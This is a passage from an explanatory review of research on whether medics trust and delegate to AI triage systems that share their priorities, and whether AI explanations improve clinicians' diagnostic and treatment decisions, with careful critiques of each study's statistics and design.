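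The divergence also ignores which choices the two agree on. Suppose the medic and the AI answer the same ten questions and each puts numbers first in eight of them. They might make their two exceptions on different questions, the medic for children and the AI for officers. They would then disagree on four of the ten questions, yet the divergence would be 0. A count of matching decisions would show this disagreement, so it makes sense to report one beside the divergence.

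Estimating a distribution takes more data than estimating an average. Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 questions per person for each scenario, which is a lot to ask of a working medic. They used fewer and filled the gaps with kernel density estimation, which replaces each answer with a small smooth hump and adds the humps together. About 12 questions per attribute were too few for a detailed profile, and a later study used only six. With so few answers, the shape of the profile depends heavily on how wide the researchers make the humps.

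Their newest approach learns more from each answer by comparing it with other people's. A larger group first answers simple questions that show their priorities directly, and then responds to the realistic scenarios, which shows how people at each attribute level tend to respond to each one. If 90 per cent of those who put numbers first treat the leg, and only 30 per cent of the others do, then seeing a new medic treat the leg triples the odds that she puts numbers first. A question that both groups answer alike gives no information about her priorities. The method no longer relies on experts' opinions of what each answer means, but it assumes that the medic's answers reflect the same priorities as the same answers in the comparison group. An experienced combat medic might leave the chest wound because she knows from practice that it will hold for ten minutes. If the comparison group lacks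 that knowledge, the method could misclassify her as someone who puts numbers first.

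## Are medics more willing to delegate to an AI that decides as they do?

When medics choose between two AIs, they usually pick the one that decides more as they do. But how closely an AI matches a medic explains only a little of how much she trusts it, and preferring one AI to another doesn't show that she would delegate a real casualty's care to either. Most of the evidence comes from vignette studies in the In the Moment programme. Researchers measure how a participant decides, show her the choices of several decision-makers, and ask how much she trusts each one and whether she would delegate to it.

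### The first two experiments

Cohn and colleagues ran the first structured test with 32 military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and civilian paramedics. Participants worked through triage scenarios in text and in virtual reality, and the team used the results to profile each person on two attributes, number of lives saved and quality of life. The team then produced AI decisions for 14 to 16 profiles and scored how closely each AI matched each participant. Participants saw only the decisions, without explanations, and didn't know whether a person or an AI had made them.

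A closer match did not predict more trust for either attribute. This is weak evidence against the hypothesis because the trial was so small. If the true correlation were 0.22, as a later study found, an experiment with 32 people and one rating from each would detect it less than a quarter of the time. Several ratings per person would make detection more likely. But Cohn's team also criticized its own scenarios and thought it had asked too few questions.

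For the next experiment, the team cut each scenario to six questions, added the injury severity scores, and showed participants the options the AI had rejected as well as the one it chose. This time, a closer match with the AI on number of lives saved predicted both trust and willingness to delegate. The results for quality of life stayed weak and inconsistent. Because the team changed several things at once, it is unclear which change mattered, or whether the first trial had missed a real effect.

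Cohn and colleagues then reanalyzed the same data using a new scoring method that compares a medic's answers with those of a larger group. With the new scores, the match predicted trust and delegation for quality of life too.

A reanalysis of this kind can show that poor measurement might have hidden an effect, which is a reasonable suspicion here because the old scores depended on experts' opinions of what each answer meant. But it can't confirm the effect, because the researchers already knew which attribute had failed when they looked for a better way to score it. If there were no relationship and a team tried five independent scoring methods, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one would seem to work would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. Methods that rescore the same answers are related, so the true figure would be lower, though still above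 5 per cent. Confirming the effect would take new participants and a scoring method chosen in advance.

### Sixty-four military medical staff

McVay and colleagues used new participants, but they tested different attributes: merit, affiliation, personal safety, and search or stay. Their study therefore supports the general hypothesis but does not settle the question about quality of life. They recruited 75 people, 52 of them combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii, and analysed results from 64.

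The team measured each participant's profile and picked the AI profiles closest to it and furthest from it. Participants then rated their trust in an AI with each of these profiles and in a baseline AI without a profile to match. Trust rose with alignment. The correlation was 0.22 when the AIs matched people on a single attribute and 0.23 when they matched on several, and neither result is likely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.002 and *p* < 0.001). Squaring these correlations shows that alignment accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in trust.

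Yet when participants had to choose between the aligned AI and the baseline, they delegated to the aligned one 85 per cent of the time, which was the target for the programme's second phase. Their preference was stronger when the AI's decisions matched their own more closely.

A correlation of 0.22 and a majority of 85 per cent can both be right because they compare different things. The correlation pools everyone's ratings, so it also picks up how generous each person is with her trust. A forced choice compares two AIs in the eyes of one person. Five invented medics, rating their trust from 1 to 10, show the difference:

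| Medic | Trust in the baseline AI | Trust in the aligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 6 |
| D | 7 | 8 |
| E | 8 | 9 |

Each of the five medics trusts the aligned AI one point more than the other, so all five would choose it, even Medic A, who hardly trusts it. But the ratings range from 2 to 9 for reasons unrelated to alignment, so the correlation between alignment and trust across the ten ratings is only 0.21.

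It's also unclear whether participants preferred the aligned AI because it matched them personally or because its priorities seemed sound. Suppose nearly every medic thinks a casualty's unit shouldn't matter much. An AI that ignores units would then count as aligned for nearly everyone, and they might prefer it regardless of whom it was built to imitate. McVay and colleagues report that the difference in alignment between the aligned and baseline AIs was larger than the variation in people's own attribute scores. If medics differ that little, participants might have preferred an AI matched to a typical medic almost as often. Researchers could test this by giving some participants an AI matched to a colleague.

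CACI's evaluation team led the study, but its named researchers include people from Kitware and Raytheon BBN, so the programme didn't fully separate builders from testers. Summerville, Marti and colleagues (2025) presented a related four-page conference paper, *A Proof-of-Concept Validation of Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes for Trustworthy AI*, in May, and two of its contributors also worked on McVay's study. In October the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025), whose title gives the same conclusion for decisions, such as triage, where experts disagree.

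### The British trials

The same month, the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) tested the programme's methods with British medics. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026, describes trials at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire. ParaData, a website on the history of Britain's airborne forces, names 16 Medical Regiment as one of the units involved.

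Dstl measured participants' attributes with scenarios, first on a desktop computer and then in virtual reality. An AI then played a lead medic whose priorities either matched the participant's or didn't. Participants reviewed the medic's responses and decided whether they would trust it enough to delegate. They learned only afterwards that it was an AI.

The four attributes were merit, affiliation, number of lives saved and quality of life, so the trials could provide the new test of quality of life that Cohn's reanalysis needs. Dstl reported no results in March, and none seem to have appeared since.

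### Do explanations add anything?

Cohn's participants had to judge a decision-maker from its choices alone. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025), another In the Moment study, tested whether reasons make a difference. Its participants were 263 people without medical training, 218 from Reddit and 45 from Amazon's crowdwork site MTurk.

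Each participant made a triage choice and then saw what a simulated AI decision-maker had chosen in a similar scenario. For example, both scenarios might offer the option of treating a child who would have a better quality of life afterwards, but the child and the injury would differ so that the resemblance wasn't obvious. The AI counted as aligned if it made the same kind of choice as the participant. One group could press a button to read an explanation of the AI's choice, a second group saw the explanation automatically, and a third got none. All participants rated their trust on a five-point scale.

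Smith and colleagues report odds ratios, which compare the odds of a higher trust rating in two situations, with 1 meaning no difference. Agreement with the AI raised the odds (ratio 1.87, *p* = 0.02). Having no explanation seemed to lower them (0.64), but the effect was not significant (*p* = 0.10). The 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated from the standard error, is about 0.38 to 1.08, which includes both a large loss of trust and none. Displaying the explanation instead of hiding it behind a button made almost no difference (0.94, *p* = 0.82).

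Smith and colleagues also conclude that explanations had their greatest effect when people already agreed with the AI. Their own table doesn't support this. The analysis includes interaction terms, which let the effect of explanations differ between agreement and disagreement. With those terms in the model, 0.64 is the effect of having no explanation *when the AI disagreed with the participant*. To get the effect when it agreed, one has to multiply by the interaction term, 1.41, which gives 0.90. The whole set of estimates looks like this, with the odds in the top left cell set to 1:

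| | AI disagreed with participant | AI agreed with participant |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation behind a button | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Explanation displayed | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| No explanation | 0.6 | 1.7 |

Compared with the group that had the button, people without explanations had 36 per cent lower odds of a higher rating when the AI disagreed with them, and 10 per cent lower odds when it agreed. These estimates point the opposite way from the stated conclusion, but they don't establish the opposite conclusion, because neither interaction term was close to significant (*p* = 0.36 and 0.89).

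The simple correlations between alignment and trust are inconclusive. In the Reddit group, the correlation was higher with a displayed explanation (0.18) than without one (0.12), which is consistent with Smith and colleagues' conclusion. In the MTurk group, it was slightly lower with an explanation (0.25) than without one (0.27), but those conditions had only 14 and 19 people. Smith and colleagues found no clear support for their prediction that trust would be highest when the AI both agreed and explained itself.

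If explanations do matter more in disagreement, it may be because a medic who would have finished dressing the chest wound needs a reason to leave it for the leg wound, while one who would have treated the leg wound anyway already has her own reasons. It is unclear whether this holds for trained medics, since these participants had little knowledge to check an explanation against.

### Choosing an AI, or refusing them all

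In McVay's forced choice, nobody could say "neither". Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, allowed people to refuse. They measured the values of 121 people in the US and UK with a questionnaire, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare a work presentation. Three AI advisers replied to each dilemma:

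- one recommended the decision that the participant's values favoured, and based its reasons on those values
- one recommended the same decision, but based its reasons on the competing value
- one based its reasons on the participant's values, but recommended the opposite decision

The last adviser would tell someone who valued caring for others above achievement to skip the party, because looking after a friendship also means not wearing yourself out.

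Participants chose this adviser most often, 40 per cent of the time, when asked whom they would consult about a similar dilemma. They chose the one that agreed on both counts 31 per cent of the time, and the one that shared only the decision 29 per cent. The result is tentative because Park and colleagues inferred each participant's favoured decision from the questionnaire instead of asking what they would do. Some people may have chosen the adviser classed as disagreeing because they actually agreed with its decision.

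Participants then considered new tasks, such as answering a hostile public comment or screening job candidates, and could reject all three advisers. They did so 12 per cent of the time when they would only consult the adviser, and 38 per cent of the time when it would act for them in the same situations. Those who let an adviser act showed no clear preference among the three. McVay's medics, by contrast, chose the aligned AI 85 per cent of the time, but they had seen the AIs decide triage cases, whereas Park's participants had not seen how the advisers would handle the new tasks.

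People with stronger priorities were also more likely to refuse some kinds of help. When offered a drafted message, the third of participants with the strongest priorities refused 41 per cent of the time, and the third with the weakest 16 per cent. In this study, people who cared strongly about one value over another wanted a personalised AI least, although it might seem to have the most to offer them. The pattern did not clearly hold for letting an adviser act, which every group often refused.

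### Knowing that it is an AI

Park's participants knew that they were choosing between AIs, while Cohn's and Dstl's did not. Hiding this makes sense if the aim is to isolate the effect of alignment, because participants who dislike AI might otherwise rate every decision-maker lower. But an army that gave medics such a system would have to tell them it was an AI, and they might then react differently to the same choices.

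Lee (2024), in *Influence of Goal Alignment on Delegation Decisions to Human and Automated Collaborators*, tested how shared goals affect delegation with 132 people, mostly recruited from a US university. Each played a doctor who could treat only 13 of 20 patients. Each patient was worth points for profit, for the severity of their condition and for the relationship that treating them would build. After choosing, participants met a human or automated collaborator whose goals were similar to theirs or different. They could then keep their own list or switch to the collaborator's. Nobody switched when the collaborator had different goals. When the goals were similar, people delegated to humans more often than to automation.

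So alignment seems to matter even when people know they are dealing with a machine, but they may be less willing to delegate to a machine to begin with. Liu and Moore (2025) likewise found that willingness to act on an AI's judgement depends partly on how positive a person already feels about AI. Those feelings would affect how much people delegate overall more than which AI they prefer, and the blinded experiments are better at measuring preference than overall delegation. However, Lee's task was a points exercise, and most of the participants weren't clinicians. A better test would be to repeat McVay's experiment and tell half the medics that the decision-makers are AIs.

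### Is the extra willingness warranted?

All these experiments measure people's willingness to delegate, not whether they should. An AI can share a medic's priorities and still misjudge a wound. *Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* (2025) argues that developers of such an AI have to guard against people trusting it too much.

The programme's researchers would answer that they are offering alignment in addition to competence. McVay and colleagues describe their aim as AI "beyond competence", which implies a system already known to be medically sound. Turek presents the alignment score as a way to establish *appropriate* trust. For difficult decisions, where there is no agreed right answer, a medic's considered willingness to delegate may be one of the few standards available.

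This is a fair answer as far as priorities go, but a medic who watches an AI make choices like hers may also come to trust its medical judgement. The published experiments can't rule this out because they varied the AI's priorities and not its competence. A direct test would show medics an AI that shares their priorities but makes a clear clinical mistake, and another that has different priorities but makes no mistake. If alignment made the mistake harder to notice, it would be causing over-reliance.

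Dstl hopes that greater confidence in delegating will let medics triage and treat larger groups more quickly, and so save lives. This depends on the AI making good decisions.

### Sharing the medic's blind spots

A related objection is that people will trust an AI because it shares their biases. Suppose a medic gives up on older casualties sooner than their injuries justify. An AI built from her past decisions will do the same, and she will probably find its decisions sensible. It would be of little use as a second opinion, because it will tend to make the same mistakes she does.

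Reasons that match the medic's own thinking could make this worse. Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026) warn in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?* that explanations built around a user's own criteria can steer her decisions, especially when the explanations are inaccurate but plausible. A medic who cares most about the number of lives saved may not look hard at a justification based on saving the most lives.

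One possible reply is that, for difficult decisions, the word "bias" assumes an error that hasn't been shown. If experts disagree about how much quality of life should count, a medic who gives it a lot of weight isn't making an error. This reply applies to some priorities, but not to a medic who misjudges older casualties' injuries. One remedy, recommended by Cohn's team, is to keep personal profiles within official medical standards.

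Another remedy is to choose carefully whom the AI copies. Turek describes aligning algorithms with "trusted humans", and Dstl imagines an experienced medic's principles guiding other practitioners. This would keep a careless medic's habits out of the system, but McVay's finding may not apply to it, because the participants preferred an AI matched to *themselves*. An AI matched to a respected surgeon might be a poor match for a young medic, and by the programme's hypothesis she should then be less willing to delegate to it. She might instead trust it because of the surgeon's reputation, but that would need to be tested separately.

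Park's results also suggest that how an AI should match a medic may depend on the job. For advice, people most often wanted an AI that shared their values but also presented opposing views. A medic with time to think might get more from such an AI than from one that repeats her own view. She has better reason to want an AI that chooses as she would when she won't review its decisions.

### Treating by need, or by unit and blame

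Merit and affiliation raise a more basic objection, because an AI that copies a medic's preferences on these attributes can end up doing what medical ethics forbids. Bobier and Hurst (2024), in *Battlefield Triage*, quote Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention, under which "only urgent medical reasons" justify treating one wounded person before another. The World Medical Association also requires doctors to choose between patients on medical criteria and without discrimination. Belonging to the medic's unit and being innocent of the attack are not medical reasons.

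Some ethicists defend favouring one's own side. Michael Gross, whom Bobier and Hurst discuss, argues that soldiers owe one another special care, as friends and relatives do, and that this duty can outweigh impartial justice even when the enemy's wounds are worse. Armies also use reverse triage, in which medics treat the lightly wounded before the worst wounded to return soldiers to the fight.

Bobier and Hurst take a narrower position. They imagine a soldier and an enemy who arrive with similar abdominal gunshot wounds when the only physician has time to stabilise one. They think any choice wrongs somebody, but that solidarity gives the physician a reason to choose her compatriot. They use nationality to break a tie between patients with equal medical need, and Dstl describes affiliation similarly, as a preference between casualties with comparable injuries.

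Software that matches a target score works as a tie-breaker only if it is designed to. In Kitware's example, the software put a comrade ahead of an enemy to match the target for ingroup bias, without first checking whether their medical needs were equal. To follow Bobier and Hurst, it would have to rank the casualties by medical need and use the medic's profile only to break ties.

A rule like this would answer most of the objection, but it would limit personalisation, because the AI could copy a medic's affiliation score only in the few cases where two casualties need help equally. The AI would have even less scope to copy her merit score, since nothing in Bobier and Hurst's argument from solidarity supports punishing a patient for causing the incident. Researchers can still measure both attributes to help medics examine their own decisions. If a medic learns that she puts her own unit first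 even when an enemy's wound is more urgent, she and her commander may want to correct that before anyone builds it into an AI.

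## Do explanations lead clinicians to better decisions?

Explanations usually improve clinicians' opinion of an AI, but adding them to the AI's prediction seldom makes clinicians' decisions much more accurate, and some make wrong advice harder to reject. Unlike the triage experiments, most research on explanations uses diagnostic tasks, where researchers can count mistakes.

### Counting the studies

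Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 medical imaging studies, covering work up to November 2025, and sorted the results by the direction of the effect.

| What researchers measured | Assessments | Better | Mixed | No effect | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety when the AI is wrong | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The first two rows look encouraging, but a tally gives a study of six doctors the same weight as one of sixty. About two thirds of the studies involved ten clinicians or fewer, and the reviewers judged only eight studies to have a low risk of bias.

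The tally also mixes two kinds of comparison. Some researchers compared an AI that explained its predictions with the same AI without explanations. Others compared it with no AI at all, so their results don't show what the explanation contributed. Suppose doctors read 70 of 100 X-rays correctly on their own, and 80 with a prediction and a heatmap. If they would have read 80 correctly with the prediction alone, the heatmap added nothing, and if they would have read 85 correctly, it made them less accurate. Measuring the heatmap's effect requires a group of doctors who see the prediction without the heatmap.

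In one of the 23 positive results, most of the improvement came from the AI's prediction rather than its explanation. Jin and colleagues asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade brain tumours on 25 MRI scans, first alone, then with an AI's prediction, then with a heatmap explaining the prediction as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 per cent to 87.7 with the prediction and 88.5 with the heatmap. The final gain of 0.8 points could easily be due to chance, and the surgeons were by then looking at each scan for the third time. When the heatmap led them to change a decision, 31 per cent of the changes were wrong.

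In another study that Ud Din and colleagues count as positive, accuracy rose from 78.8 to 80.9 per cent with similar cases. They call this increase significant, but the original paper reports that it was not. So at least two of the 23 studies are weak evidence that explanations improve decisions.

### Separating the explanation from the prediction

The results of other studies that separate the two mostly match Jin's. Rezaeian and colleagues gave 28 clinicians an AI for diagnosing breast cancer and added detail in stages, including maps of where the tumour was. The clinicians found the detailed displays harder to understand than the simplest one and diagnosed less accurately with them, but trusted the AI just as much. Natali and colleagues added coloured heatmaps to the AI predictions they showed 16 orthopaedists, and the orthopaedists' accuracy did not improve.

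The largest experiment that Ud Din and colleagues discuss falls outside their tally, because people designed its explanations by hand. In it, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Heatmaps, with or without numerical details, did not reduce their reliance on wrong suggestions. No software computed these explanations, so a faulty method is unlikely to be the cause. An eye-tracking study suggests that physicians may instead overlook warning signs in explanations, since they gave the explanations no more attention when the AI's advice was unsafe.

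Much of this research rests on the hope that an explanation will expose a bad model. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients whose acute respiratory failure might be caused by pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI predictions shown to the clinicians came from deliberately biased models, such as one that leaned heavily towards pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps as explanations, which for the biased models highlighted parts of the X-ray that had nothing to do with the diagnosis.

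Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. The ordinary AI raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 points with them, as clinicians mostly followed the models even when the heatmaps showed evidence of bias. The heatmaps therefore recovered about two of the eleven points lost, but this estimate is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2.

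A later study by Bergomi and colleagues tested other kinds of explanation and also included deliberately wrong predictions. The ten clinicians followed the AI 86 per cent of the time, whichever explanation they saw.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) describes an AI that marked the features of a mole that dermatologists look for. Compared with an AI that gave no explanations, it made clinicians more confident in their diagnoses and more trusting of the system, but no more accurate. The rise in trust was related to how closely the AI's explanations matched the clinicians' own. People seem to trust an explanation because it resembles their own reasoning, which is close to the definition of plausibility.

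Several studies measure only clinicians' opinions of explanations. When Brown and colleagues showed 39 nurses and physicians three kinds of explanation for a patient's risk, feature attributions most increased their trust in the model and their sense of understanding it. The model had rated all five patients as high risk, and an expert had confirmed that they appeared to be. Because participants never saw a prediction they should have rejected, the study can't show whether the extra trust was warranted. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), physicians rated written arguments built from attributions as more plausible than ones built from counterfactuals, but the ratings don't show which would have helped them diagnose. Clinicians' sense of understanding is also unreliable. Ud Din and colleagues describe a test in which 27 ophthalmologists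 often overestimated how well they understood an AI's output.

### When a language model gives the reasons

Written reasons are easier to follow than a heatmap, and that may be their main danger. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs with help from an AI that was right about ten of them. The help came either before or after they had made their own judgment. Some people saw only the prediction and the model's confidence. Others also saw a heatmap, similar images, or a few sentences from GPT-4V, a language model that can read images. GPT-4V gave reasons for the other model's prediction, whether it was right or wrong.

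The table gives the change in people's accuracy, in percentage points.

| Display | All images | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written reasons | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations did best overall but worst when the AI was wrong. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but benign mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation cited the mole's asymmetry. The asymmetry was real, since such moles are often irregular. According to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, vague or generic explanations were more convincing to lay people.

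The overall gain from written reasons depends on how often the AI is right. Compared with the bare prediction, they added 4.8 points on images the AI got right and subtracted a further 6.5 on those it got wrong. The AI was right on 10 of 12 images, so the net gain was 4.8 × 10/12 − 6.5 × 2/12, or about 2.9 points. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, the gain would disappear once it was right less than about 58 per cent of the time. This calculation also gives a missed melanoma the same weight as a false alarm.

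A person who always followed the AI's advice would have scored 83 per cent, while people who used its help averaged 76 per cent. Anything that made them follow the advice more often was therefore likely to raise their scores. That is a real benefit when the AI is good, but presenting the advice more forcefully would provide it just as well. These explanations did not help people verify the advice, which Fok and Weld say an explanation should do.

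Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming the skin disease in a photograph without a list to choose from. Without AI help, the physicians put the right disease first 11.5 per cent of the time. Seeing the AI's prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and seeing it with written reasons raised it by 17.7, though the difference may be due to chance. Wrong advice hardly changed their accuracy, whichever explanation came with it, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the physicians' expertise.

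The design makes that hard to establish. When physicians are right about only one case in nine, bad advice can't lower their accuracy much. The two tasks also differ in how well their scores reflect over-reliance. With only two possible answers, anyone who switches to the AI's wrong answer gives up a correct one and loses a point. But with hundreds of possible diseases, a physician can switch from her own wrong answer to the AI's, and her score stays at zero even though she relied on the AI too much.

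A comparison with 320 medical students on the same photographs is fairer, and the students relied on the AI more than the physicians did. But one of the measures behind this result classes people as deferential if they were right only when the AI was right. Someone who never follows the AI would also fit that description if they couldn't diagnose the two or three cases it gets wrong. Some of the difference between students and physicians may therefore be due to knowledge rather than willingness to defer.

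Written reasons had one clearer benefit for the physicians, whose confidence matched their accuracy better with the reasons (a correlation of 0.49) than without any AI (0.08). A doctor who knows which of her diagnoses are likely to be wrong can refer those patients to a dermatologist, even if her own accuracy hasn't improved.

Radiologists may gain more from explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 published cases, each with a short history and a CT or MRI image. A control group of 24 worked without AI, and the others received GPT-4's output in one of three forms.

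| Form of advice | Radiologists | AI's first diagnosis right | Gain over no AI | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no reasoning | 24 | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| A list of five possible diagnoses | 30 | 65% | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the accompanying explanation was itself correct.

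Only the step-by-step group clearly beat the radiologists without AI. It also beat the group that saw a plain diagnosis, by 7.2 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). But GPT-4 got one more case in 20 right when it wrote out its steps, so some of the radiologists' gain could come from better advice rather than the explanation.

Spitzer and colleagues checked this in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained. When they kept only the cases where all three forms were equally right or equally wrong, the advantage was no longer statistically significant. Radiologists scored 94 per cent with the steps, 96 with the list and 90 with the plain diagnosis. The second check excludes the cases where the forms differed most, so it may have missed a real effect, but the question remains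 open.

They think the steps helped radiologists spot GPT-4's errors, but their figures support this only when the steps are compared with the list. Radiologists who saw the steps followed wrong diagnoses about 30 per cent of the time, no less often than those who saw a plain diagnosis. When the diagnosis was right but the steps contained a mistake, radiologists still followed it 94 per cent of the time, which doesn't suggest that they were judging the advice by its reasoning. The finding about the list is firmer. Five named diseases look like a complete set, so radiologists may have stopped considering others.

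The radiologists in all three groups found the advice about equally helpful, so asking them which form to use would have been no guide.

### Showing similar cases

Comparing a patient with a similar case takes a clinician more effort than looking at the coloured areas of a heatmap. Ud Din and colleagues think this effort is why examples did better than heatmaps in their review, but the evidence that effort made the difference is weaker than the review implies.

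The figures of 78.8 and 80.9 per cent come from Cabitza, Natali and colleagues' *Never tell me the odds* (2024), in which sixteen orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures in 18 X-rays. For each X-ray, the doctor recorded a first diagnosis, and the software then retrieved three similar X-rays with known diagnoses, two that matched the doctor's and one that didn't. The doctor then gave a final diagnosis. The software offered no diagnosis of its own, so this is one of the few experiments where the effect of the cases can't be confused with the effect of a prediction.

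The doctors changed 16 of their 288 decisions. Eleven changes corrected a mistake and five introduced one, which cut the total from 61 mistakes to 55. Cabitza and colleagues report a *p*-value of 0.53 for the improvement, but their test treats the first and final diagnoses as if they came from different doctors, which makes a real change harder to detect. In a test of the 16 changes alone, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 5 would occur about 21 per cent of the time if corrections and new mistakes were equally likely. This is stronger evidence of improvement, but still not proof. The study also had no group that looked at the X-rays again without the software, so the second look alone may explain some of the corrections.

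Six of the ten specialists became more accurate and none of the six residents did, even though the residents rated the cases as more useful. With so few doctors this could be chance, but it is another instance of doctors' ratings of usefulness not matching the effect on their decisions.

Xu's experiment compared similar images directly with heatmaps, though only among lay people. Similar images raised accuracy slightly more than heatmaps did when the AI was right and lowered it slightly more when the AI was wrong, so they pushed people somewhat more strongly towards the AI's answer. This may be because every image came from the category the AI had predicted. If the AI said melanoma, people saw only melanomas, and a mole that looks like a melanoma will resemble some of them. Gates and colleagues found that a case's similarity to the new one affected how convincing people found it and how far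 they trusted the system, so a close match with the wrong label could be especially misleading.

The doctors in Cabitza's study also saw an argument for the other side. In a later experiment, his group gave ten clinicians explanations both for and against a diagnosis. Ud Din and colleagues report that accuracy improved and that the clinicians' trust followed the AI's reliability more closely. Of the six studies that tested safety directly, they identify only these two as having a positive result. The two studies included 26 clinicians in total.

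The other evidence for examples is even weaker as a guide to clinical decisions. In the review's most rigorous study, Mertes and colleagues randomly assigned 118 people to see either heatmaps or images altered to show what would have changed the AI's answer. The altered images led to better understanding, trust and satisfaction, but the participants weren't clinicians. Gallée and colleagues studied six clinicians and found that explanations that included prototypes raised confidence in the AI's wrong predictions as well as its right ones.

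These studies give some reason to prefer showing clinicians cases both for and against a prediction, but little reason to think that similar cases in general protect against error. None of the studies compared one-sided cases, two-sided cases, heatmaps and no explanation for the same predictions, which is the experiment needed to settle the question.

### Advice that physicians improved

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which blood pressure can collapse. Physicians treat the collapse with fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels, but too much of either can do harm and experts often disagree about the balance. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, studied an AI that chooses a treatment by looking up similar patients:

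1. A neural network turns the patient's record for the last four hours into a list of numbers.
2. The software finds the 100 past records with the most similar numbers.
3. It groups them by treatment, using four levels of fluid management and three of vasopressors, which makes 12 combinations.
4. For each combination, it works out what share of those patients died in hospital.
5. It recommends the combination with the lowest share.

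This is close to case-based reasoning, with the advantage that every past case has an outcome. It also shares two of the method's weaknesses. First, if the 100 records were spread evenly, each treatment would have about eight, so a single death would change its estimated risk by 12 percentage points. Second, physicians give more vasopressors to sicker patients, which can make the drugs look deadlier than they are.

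Sivaraman and colleagues first tested the AI on the records of 6,928 patients it had not seen. Its recommendations did better overall than what the patients' physicians had done, on a score that combined survival with changes in the severity of illness. This advantage disappeared in complex cases where many organ systems showed abnormal results or the plausible treatments differed widely, which are the cases where a physician is most likely to want advice.

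They then gave six such cases to 228 American critical care physicians. Each physician decided four to six of the cases, choosing among 14 to 16 treatments, and had the AI's help on all but one. A panel of five experts had already rated every treatment, and a choice counted as optimal if no other treatment for that patient was rated higher. The physicians saw the AI's advice in one of three forms.

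| Display | Optimal choices | Expected if physicians had always followed it |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw the AI's recommendation chose well 56.3 per cent of the time, more often than any other group, even though the recommendation was the best treatment only 31.8 per cent of the time. This gap means they were not simply following the AI. Their lead over the group told what to avoid was statistically significant (*p* = 0.002), but their nine-point lead over unaided physicians could be due to chance (*p* = 0.077).

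Part of the answer is that physicians adjusted the advice. If the AI recommended a litre of fluid and no vasopressor, for example, a physician might accept the fluid and add one vasopressor. This is a neighbouring plan, meaning one that changes one part of the treatment by one step. When the advice was poor, physicians who saw it chose neighbouring plans 39 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for unaided physicians on the same kind of case. When the advice was good, they did so 21 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for unaided physicians. So they tended to stay close to poor advice without accepting it, and the neighbouring plans they chose were optimal far more often than plans further away.

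The physicians also copied some bad advice. The share choosing exactly what the AI recommended rose from 8 to 27 per cent, and it rose about as much for poor recommendations as for good ones. The group both over-relied on the AI and intelligently corrected it. Recording whether each physician "followed the AI" would have missed the corrections, because an adjusted plan would count as a rejection.

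The result on adjustments calls for some caution because it comes from a secondary analysis. Neighbouring plans can also be optimal simply because the experts' preferred treatment happened to be one step from the AI's. If it had been further away, the same habit of staying close to the AI's plan would have led physicians to the wrong treatment.

Sivaraman and colleagues suspect that a single clear recommendation made physicians think again about the patient when it clashed with their own view. Seven of the 158 who left comments described something like this, and five of those seven had seen the recommended treatment. One wrote that it felt as if someone were watching and judging the decision. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* describes a similar effect in lay people reading radiology reports. When both the person and the AI had been wrong, people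 moved to the right answer after seeing the explanation for the AI's wrong answer.

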